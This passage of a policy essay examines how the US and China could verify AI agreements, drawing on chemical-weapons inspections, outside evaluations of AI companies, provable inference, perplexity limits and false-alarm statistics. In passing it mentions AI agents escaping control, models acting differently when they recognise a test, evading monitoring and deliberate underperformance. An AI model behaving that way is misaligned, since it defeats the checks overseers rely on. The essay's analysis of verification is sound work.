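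These accounts are less reliable than the ink plant's. Making ink uses up thiodiglycol, but a wholesaler can rank the same places again whenever there is a traffic jam, so an honest firm's requests will often outnumber its deliveries. Inspectors could allow for this by counting different places instead of requests. They would still have to set a margin for cancelled orders and typing errors, and if it were 5 percent, the wholesaler could rank 30 targets a day without anyone asking why.

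## What AI companies can prove about themselves

An AI company has better evidence about its models than an inspector could get from power cables or customs records. It keeps the training logs and test results, and it employs the people who did the work. Others can use that evidence only if they have a reason to believe the company. Customers, the company's own government and a rival state have very different reasons for believing it.

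### Customers, governments and rivals

Suppose an American company announces that its newest model can't help anyone design a nerve agent. A hospital that rents the model will probably accept this, because it has a contract and can sue if the claim is false. The American government can order the company to hand over its test records and prosecute it for forging them, but the Chinese government can do neither.

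A rival state also has to allow for secret government orders to companies. American law lets the FBI demand certain customer records from some companies and forbid them to disclose the demand. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires companies to help the intelligence services and keep the work secret. Neither law mentions forging safety tests, but a rival can't rule out that a government determined to cheat would order that too. A company's managers may also be honest but ill-informed. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a company may see very little of what its country's armed forces do with a model.

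Chemical companies never had to convince foreign governments by themselves. Under the CWC, the state makes the declaration, and other states hold it responsible if the figures are wrong. National law requires an ink company to report its thiodiglycol and admit OPCW inspectors. The company can hide its recipe, but it can't choose the inspectors or delete parts of their report. By contrast, AI companies have mostly invited evaluators themselves and decided what to show them, and they often keep the right to remove material before publication.

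### What outside evaluators have seen

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists human-led audits among its routes to verification and warns that companies' reports on themselves don't replace outside oversight. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has carried out several human-led reviews. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, and later shared more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot on the danger that AI agents working inside the companies might escape their control. METR published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

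These reviews can go against the company. METR (2026) examined the part about automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of the faults was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use that provided little evidence of the overall risk.

Anthropic's August report shows why access to private records matters. The public version described the speed-up that AI had brought to the company's research as large but still short of double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly exceeded two overall. The evaluator METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public description was a fair summary of the central estimate, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how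 close that estimate was to double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own measurements. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. By comparison, an OPCW team gets at most four days at the ink plant. But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

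METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Readers could not check most of the reasons because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing secrets that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings. That is a safeguard for American readers who already know METR's work, but a Chinese official would have to take METR's word about the redacted evidence, and both METR and Anthropic are American.

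### Resident evaluators and whistleblowers

An evaluator who stays in the building is harder to deceive than one who visits, because the company has no time to hide evidence and the evaluator learns what normal work looks like. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much research AI does by itself and how the company divides its compute. Inspectors could compare the compute figure with an inventory of chips, but they would have no such outside check on the share of research that AI does. Dario Amodei also wants to make resident evaluators compulsory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists evaluators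 "with employee-like access" among the principles he proposes for legislation.

Governments have promised much less so far. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. A company can decide that testing isn't appropriate and still keep that promise. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

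A proposed American law would be closer to the chemical model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the draft had one Republican backer in early December. If it passed, the American government would no longer depend on companies to invite it in. The Chinese government would gain less, because the evaluators would work for its rival and might receive secret orders. For a treaty, some of the evaluators would have to come from the other side or from an international body, as OPCW inspectors do.

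Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Whistleblower protection is another of the UN board's routes, and it works best when an employee wants to warn a regulator at home. If the employee tells a rival state instead, their own government may treat it as espionage. Mirzayanov went to jail just for talking to the press, and Pasechnik had to defect before he could speak. An agreement could help by giving staff a legal right to speak to its inspectors. Staff would still have to trust their government to respect that right, and those on secret military projects probably would not.

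### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype of "provable inference" that it had publicly committed to build. Provable inference is a way of tying a model's outputs to a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

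A company can publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, then send with each answer a zero-knowledge proof that weights with that fingerprint produced the answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one H100 produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights, at about 110 tokens a second. An ordinary processor could check a proof in about 17 seconds without seeing the weights. The only earlier proof for that model had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Because Claude helped to write FlashProve, the team also produced machine-checked proofs of its main security guarantees.

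Producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing the answer, so no company will do it for every answer. But a company could do it for a sample. If customers requested proofs for one answer in a thousand, choosing which ones after receiving them, the proofs would add 7 to 9.5 percent to the chip time. A company that swapped in a cheaper model for every answer would soon fail to produce a requested proof.

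Unlike a signed report from a chip, such a proof doesn't depend on the chip maker, and a Chinese official could check it on a Chinese computer. It would persuade all three audiences of the same narrow claim, that a certain model wrote a certain answer. It wouldn't show what else the model can do or which other models the company is running. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, counts three models from August, September and November that Anthropic has plotted on its charts but never released, so no customer has an answer from them to check.

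### The argument over perplexity

Late in 2026, the companies began to discuss limits that would also cover unreleased models. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and cross a limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

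Their yardstick is perplexity. A developer shows the model a text, one token at a time, and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens,

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a set perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which ranks models in the same order.

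Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. These gaps are serious, but negotiators could fill them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more basic problem on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

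The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the comparisons Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

| OpenAI models | Loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Even if OpenAI measured the loss correctly, outside evaluators repeated the test, and a cryptographic proof confirmed the exact result, other governments still wouldn't know whether the company had kept its promise about how capable its models are. The CWC's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals doesn't have this problem, because a second stage of processing can't make a tonne of sarin fifteen times deadlier without changing what inspectors would find.

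Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise a model's perplexity with almost no loss in performance. If a model had a perplexity of 3.8 and the minimum allowed were 4, the developer could add a step that takes 5 percent of the probability from every token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Each correct token would then get about 0.95 times its old probability, and the perplexity would rise to about 3.8 ÷ 0.95, or 4. The most likely token would still be the most likely, so a model that always picks it would give exactly the same answers. An inspector who read the code would notice this step, but Kaplan is thinking of changes to the training method, which would be much harder to tell from ordinary design choices.

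The third objection is that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models act against their developers' intentions. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but a developer that wants to stay under a limit has a reason to make its model do badly on any test. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so under a treaty with a limit of 2, both sides could have claimed to be right.

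Compute limits can also fail without anyone cheating. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. A treaty with the 10²⁶ threshold from the imaginary promise would have missed these models, even if inspectors had counted every chip correctly.

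### What would persuade Beijing and Washington

METR and all four companies in its pilot are American. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Anthropic relied mainly on American standards for an American product when it restricted its model Mythos in April. He says access followed political alliances more than safety records. Dong thinks the dangers are real but that terms such as "safety case" also protect some companies from competition. He accepts that Washington has equally little reason to rely on a safety pledge that no outsider has verified. He proposes building the technical checks without waiting for trust, as the superpowers did in the Cold War.

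The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have published the weights of many of their models, something the leading American companies mostly don't do. An American laboratory can download one and test whether it will help with a nerve agent, rather than relying on the company's word. But published weights provide no information about any stronger model the company keeps private.

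For closed models, Dong wants tests that scientists from several countries design together and third parties can repeat. He warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so one certificate at release would not be enough. The choice of questions would also cause arguments. A developer that knows them in advance can train the model to fail, but if only the other side knows them, asking them reveals what that side knows about making weapons. A speaker at *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed confidential tests as a way around this, like the British pilot with Anthropic, in which the auditor doesn't have to show the developer its questions. Two governments could each bring their own questions, but they would first need a computer that both trusted.

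## Handling secrets, doubtful findings and violations

Even if both governments trusted the computer that checked compliance, each would search the other's reports for secrets as well as violations. Some results would also have no obvious explanation, and leaders would have to decide whether they came from a faulty disk or a secret training run, and how to respond.

### What a compliance report gives away

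An agreement might require each country to report every day how many of its chips are training models. If a country reported 100,000 H100s busy for 29 days, a rival could work out that a model trained with about 10²⁶ operations was nearly ready. A three-day gap would suggest a breakdown. If one site always changed its routine during military exercises, the rival could guess that it served the military.

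*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes similar risks for an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. An inspector who asked about chip inventories, network traffic and running times could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a company organises its most valuable work. Analysts could combine these figures with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. They could also store the figures and search them again years later with better software.

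Limiting the reports to "yes" or "no" helps only if the verifier can't choose the questions freely. Otherwise, a verifier could ask whether more than half the chips were being used for training, then whether more than three-quarters were, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers are enough to find the share to within 1 percentage point. The agreement would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

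Such a system needs what Daley calls filterability. Inspectors must be able to separate the answer about compliance from the secrets around it, and the inspected side must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The OPCW's instruments do something like this when they report only whether a sample matches a listed chemical. Cankaya's design for data centres partly meets this requirement. The owner receives a copy of everything the network tap sends out, but can't confirm that the verifier later deleted the data. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that this would work against a hostile state across a whole agreement.

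### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that fear of spying and doubts about compliance can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival with more doubts. Better analysis settles some of those doubts but also extracts more secrets from the same data, so the inspected government assumes the worst and restricts access further. Politicians in the rival state point to the remaining doubts and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

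Governments have sought to restrict verification because they feared exposing secrets. In 2001, for example, American officials objected that a full biodefence declaration would show an enemy where the country's defences were weak. But governments can become less afraid once they have tried an inspection. Britain staged practice inspections at secret military sites in the 1980s and then supported a treaty that allowed real ones.

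Data can sometimes be withheld from inspectors without leaving them in more doubt. The ink company can hide its recipe without making its thiodiglycol any harder to account for, and a government can let inspectors count chips without showing them what the chips compute. But to check how an AI system is used, inspectors need evidence from users' requests, which are also the information being kept secret. Daley's argument is therefore much stronger for a promise about use than for one about chips.

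Better analysis surely exposes more secrets, but some would be exposed without any agreement. Each government already photographs the other's data centres from space, so a declaration gives away only what the other side couldn't have worked out by itself. Stored data is a more serious worry. A training schedule from 2026 will probably be of little use in 2030, but a record that links a site to the armed forces may still be valuable.

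Domestic opponents do raise the standard of proof, though they don't always win. The US Senate approved the missile treaty that Shultz defended in 1988 and the chemical treaty in 1997, even though verification could not catch every violation of either. Daley's loop is a real danger, but governments can interrupt it, most easily by choosing promises that inspectors can check without seeing much else.

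### One failed check

Suppose a verifier asks for the stored copy of one chatbot request in a Chinese data centre. Computers in the sealed room calculate the copy's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and it doesn't match the one the network tap recorded. Changing a single character changes the hash completely, so the verifier can't tell from the mismatch whether a disk has lost one bit or somebody has replaced the whole request.

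Several explanations are innocent. The disk may be failing, an update may have changed how the site saves its files, or the tap may have recorded the hash wrongly. But the owner may have altered the request to hide forbidden work, or the verifier may have rigged the tap to get an excuse for a closer look. A hacker working for a third country may also have interfered to make the two governments blame each other.

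The pattern of further mismatches would help to separate these explanations. A failing disk corrupts the files stored on it, whoever sent them, and a bad update causes mismatches from the time it is installed. Mismatches that affect one customer's files on several disks are much harder to explain innocently.

The table sets out an imaginary procedure with invented deadlines, counted from the alarm.

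| Deadline | The owner provides | The verifier provides | Who judges | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | A second copy of the file, kept in another building | The tap's fault log | The computers in the sealed room | Engineers take over |
| 3 days | The disk's error log and 1,000 neighbouring records, which stay in the room | The tap, for both sides to examine | Engineers from both countries | The owner stops the suspect chips |
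| 7 days | A visit to the hall, under managed access | Any other evidence it is willing to share | A joint panel, which writes a factual report | The report goes to both governments |
| 14 days | A formal explanation | A formal reply | The two governments | Agreed penalties begin |

Stopping the chips on the third day matters because 10,000 H100s could fine-tune a model trained with 10²⁶ operations almost five times in a fortnight. The stoppage would cost an honest owner money, so the agreement should probably compensate owners whose explanation holds up.

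A panel with equal numbers from two rival states could easily deadlock. The chemical treaty avoids this by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects. Two governments could similarly agree that a case moves to the next step automatically unless both want to drop it. The engineers would establish what happened to the file, but only the governments could declare a violation.

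Neither government has an obvious body to put on the panel. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has most of the US government's expertise in testing models but can't regulate anyone, while security agencies have more authority but less testing experience. China also lacks an evaluator with clear authority.

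Penalties would need to grow with the evidence. Daley suggests extra inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. One unexplained file might justify extra checks for a month, while a pattern of altered files from one customer might justify suspending market access. Governments should agree on these rules before an alarm, because afterwards each would argue for the rule that suited it.

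Some alarms would leave no time for such a procedure. American and Chinese security experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, one government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. According to anonymous sources in TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), an AI-assisted intelligence report nearly caused a confrontation in the spring of 2026 by wrongly suggesting that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the report and found that a chatbot had produced part of it.

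### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alarms than inspectors can investigate. Suppose they screen 10 million records a year, of which 100 hide a violation. The screening program flags 99 percent of those 100 records but also 0.1 percent of the innocent ones. Later checks clear most of the false alarms but wrongly dismiss some of the real ones. All the rates in the table are assumptions.

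| Stage | Violations left | Innocent records left | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After automatic screening | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| After comparison with a second copy | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| After joint examination by engineers | 80 | 5 | 94% |

A government that accused its rival after the automatic screening would be wrong 99 percent of the time. If it waited until after all three stages, it would be wrong only 6 percent of the time, but it would miss 20 of the 100 violations. The table assumes that the stages fail independently. If a whole batch of disks had the same defect, the second copies would be wrong too, and the comparison would clear far fewer false alarms.

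Inspectors could also watch the total number of alarms. If honest work produces 10,000 alarms a year, chance would usually move that total by only a hundred or two. Inspectors who knew this from long experience could treat a year with 10,500 as strong evidence that something had changed, even if nobody could say which alarms were extra. But the 100 violations in the example would be too few to stand out from normal variation. A cheat could also run old, unreliable equipment from the start, so that inspectors came to see frequent faults as normal.

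### When cheating pays

A government that weighs up the costs and benefits has no reason to cheat if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a government would gain 10 units of value from a secret model, but would lose 50 through lost trade and extra inspections if it were caught. Cheating would then do it more harm than good on average if the chance of detection were above 20 percent.

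Checks that miss most violations can still deter a government that has to hide a violation for a long time. If inspectors had a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a secret training run, they would have a 46 percent chance of discovering it within a year. Disguising a training run can also double the compute it needs, and a government can't openly sell a model that it claims not to have.

Excuses weaken deterrence. Suppose inspectors notice 80 percent of violations, but the cheater blames a faulty disk and other governments believe it three times out of four. The chance of being penalised falls to 20 percent, which is only just enough to deter cheating. Penalising every mismatch wouldn't solve the problem, because honest countries would be penalised for ordinary faults. If an honest country had a 90 percent chance of being penalised, cheating would raise that chance only to 98 percent,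 which is too small an increase to deter it.

The timing of the response matters even more. The formula assumes that the cheater keeps the gain after being caught. If other governments can stop the run before the model exists, the cheater loses the gain as well, and cheating stops paying when

chance of detection > gain ÷ (gain + cost)

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the chance of detection needed to deter a cheater falls only from 20 to 17 percent if discovery comes before the cheater benefits rather than afterwards. But if the model is worth 100, a 67 percent chance of detecting the cheating in time would be enough. Even certain detection afterwards wouldn't be, because the penalty of 50 would be smaller than the gain.

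Daley also argues, without giving figures, that detecting a run after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. The 100,000 H100s mentioned earlier could finish a run in 29 days, while the OPCW allows 30 days to complete an inspection report with the inspected government's comments. An AI agreement would need checks during training and a much faster procedure than the OPCW's.

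It might also need a penalty larger than any government would impose. Daley accepts that if a temporary lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the leading state would have little reason to join an agreement. He thinks monitoring is more plausible if neither side can be sure its lead will last.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about other issues, including how the inspections would work, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

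Science could contribute to this dispute by estimating how likely a given number of inspections is to catch a secret test. Suppose there were 20 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors randomly chose which tremors to investigate. Three visits would have a 60 percent chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and seven visits would have a 92 percent chance. The calculation can't show whether 60 percent is enough, because that depends on how much damage a secret test would do, what else might expose it and how much a government minds having foreign inspectors on its territory.

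Daley draws on the historian Nancy Gallagher's account of these arguments. A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a very large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work or whether digging the cavity would reveal the plan. Opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised the difficulties. Both sides used correct technical claims to defend standards they had chosen for other reasons.

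An AI agreement would face similar arguments. A critic can always describe a data centre too small, a disguise too good or a training method too efficient for inspectors to detect. Some of these objections will expose real faults, while others will be attempts to kill the agreement with requirements that no system could meet. A useful test is to ask how much the proposed violation would cost and what the cheater would gain.

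Politicians can also set the standard too low. A president who is eager to sign a treaty may declare weak checks adequate, and may then find it easier to accept a rival's denial than a report that suggests a violation.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under Donald Trump, which the Asia Society attributes partly to the use of generalist diplomats to run them. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks.

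On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported deep mistrust, including American accusations of AI theft, but also experts' hopes of cooperation against shared dangers such as cyberattacks. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue, which the Americans called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

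The dialogue was due to meet in November, but public reports do not make clear whether it did. As of mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying only that AI should always remain under human control, and doesn't mention military decisions. Even Bessent's version doesn't define "major" or "involved",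 so an officer who spends five seconds approving a computer's list of targets could count as involved.

Five days later the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western experts (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how governments could turn broad goals into checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight, proof and infrastructure.

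| Step | What it provides | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Talks about the risks and benefits of AI | None |
| Incident channel | Warnings about serious incidents | None |
| Statement on military AI | A human role in major operations, according to Bessent | None announced |
| Safe AI Forum paper | Options for checking future promises | Its main subject, but it binds nobody |

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding) rather than arms control. They could still be useful. During the incident with the Chinese ship, American officials could have used such a channel to ask Beijing about the cargo, though they could not have checked the answer. A government can also decide not to report an incident.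 IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two sides also consult each other and review what happened after an incident, which would at least give them a way to discuss an unexplained alarm.

Sceptics have good reasons to expect little more. Trump has called AI safety concerns a "hoax", as TechSpot notes, and both governments want to win the competition. The talks themselves may also reveal secrets. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former American officials as saying that such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready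 to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

Advocates reply that verification is meant for governments that don't trust each other. Amodo points to the nuclear agreements, which rivals reached with the help of technical checks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further and propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and curbing risky research until development could proceed safely. The nuclear agreements show that hostility alone doesn't rule out inspections. But the superpowers decided they wanted limits before they argued about how to check them, and the United States and China have not yet agreed on any limit for AI.

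### Testing the checks together

The two governments could test verification methods before agreeing on limits. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley recommends similar work for AI, in much shorter rounds, which could begin with unofficial exercises or with each country running the same test separately.

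Exchanging methods for testing whether models are dangerous would be an easier place to start. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers this one of the most valuable possible results of the talks, and *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the governments plan to exchange testing practices. Tests of whether a model can help someone build nuclear or biological weapons may be the most promising, because neither government wants that knowledge to spread to terrorists or other states. Such exchanges would build working relationships between experts, but they wouldn't show either side how to catch the other breaking a promise.

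Engineers from both countries could rent a few hundred ordinary chips and run a model that anyone can download, so neither side would put secrets at risk. One team would try to hide a training run while the other looked for it, and then they would swap roles. They would record how often the searchers found the run, how long it took and how often honest work set off an alarm. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate was below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 checks of honest work without a false alarm, which is practical if software does the checking.

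They should also test for leaks. Each team could give the other's analysts a month of compliance reports and ask them to work out when training started, which chips failed and what the owner planned to do next. If the analysts guessed correctly, the engineers could remove details from the reports and repeat the test.

Publishing every disguise that worked would show future cheats how to avoid detection. Daley suggests keeping the sensitive methods with a panel that both sides trust and releasing only its conclusions, with the range of uncertainty around each.
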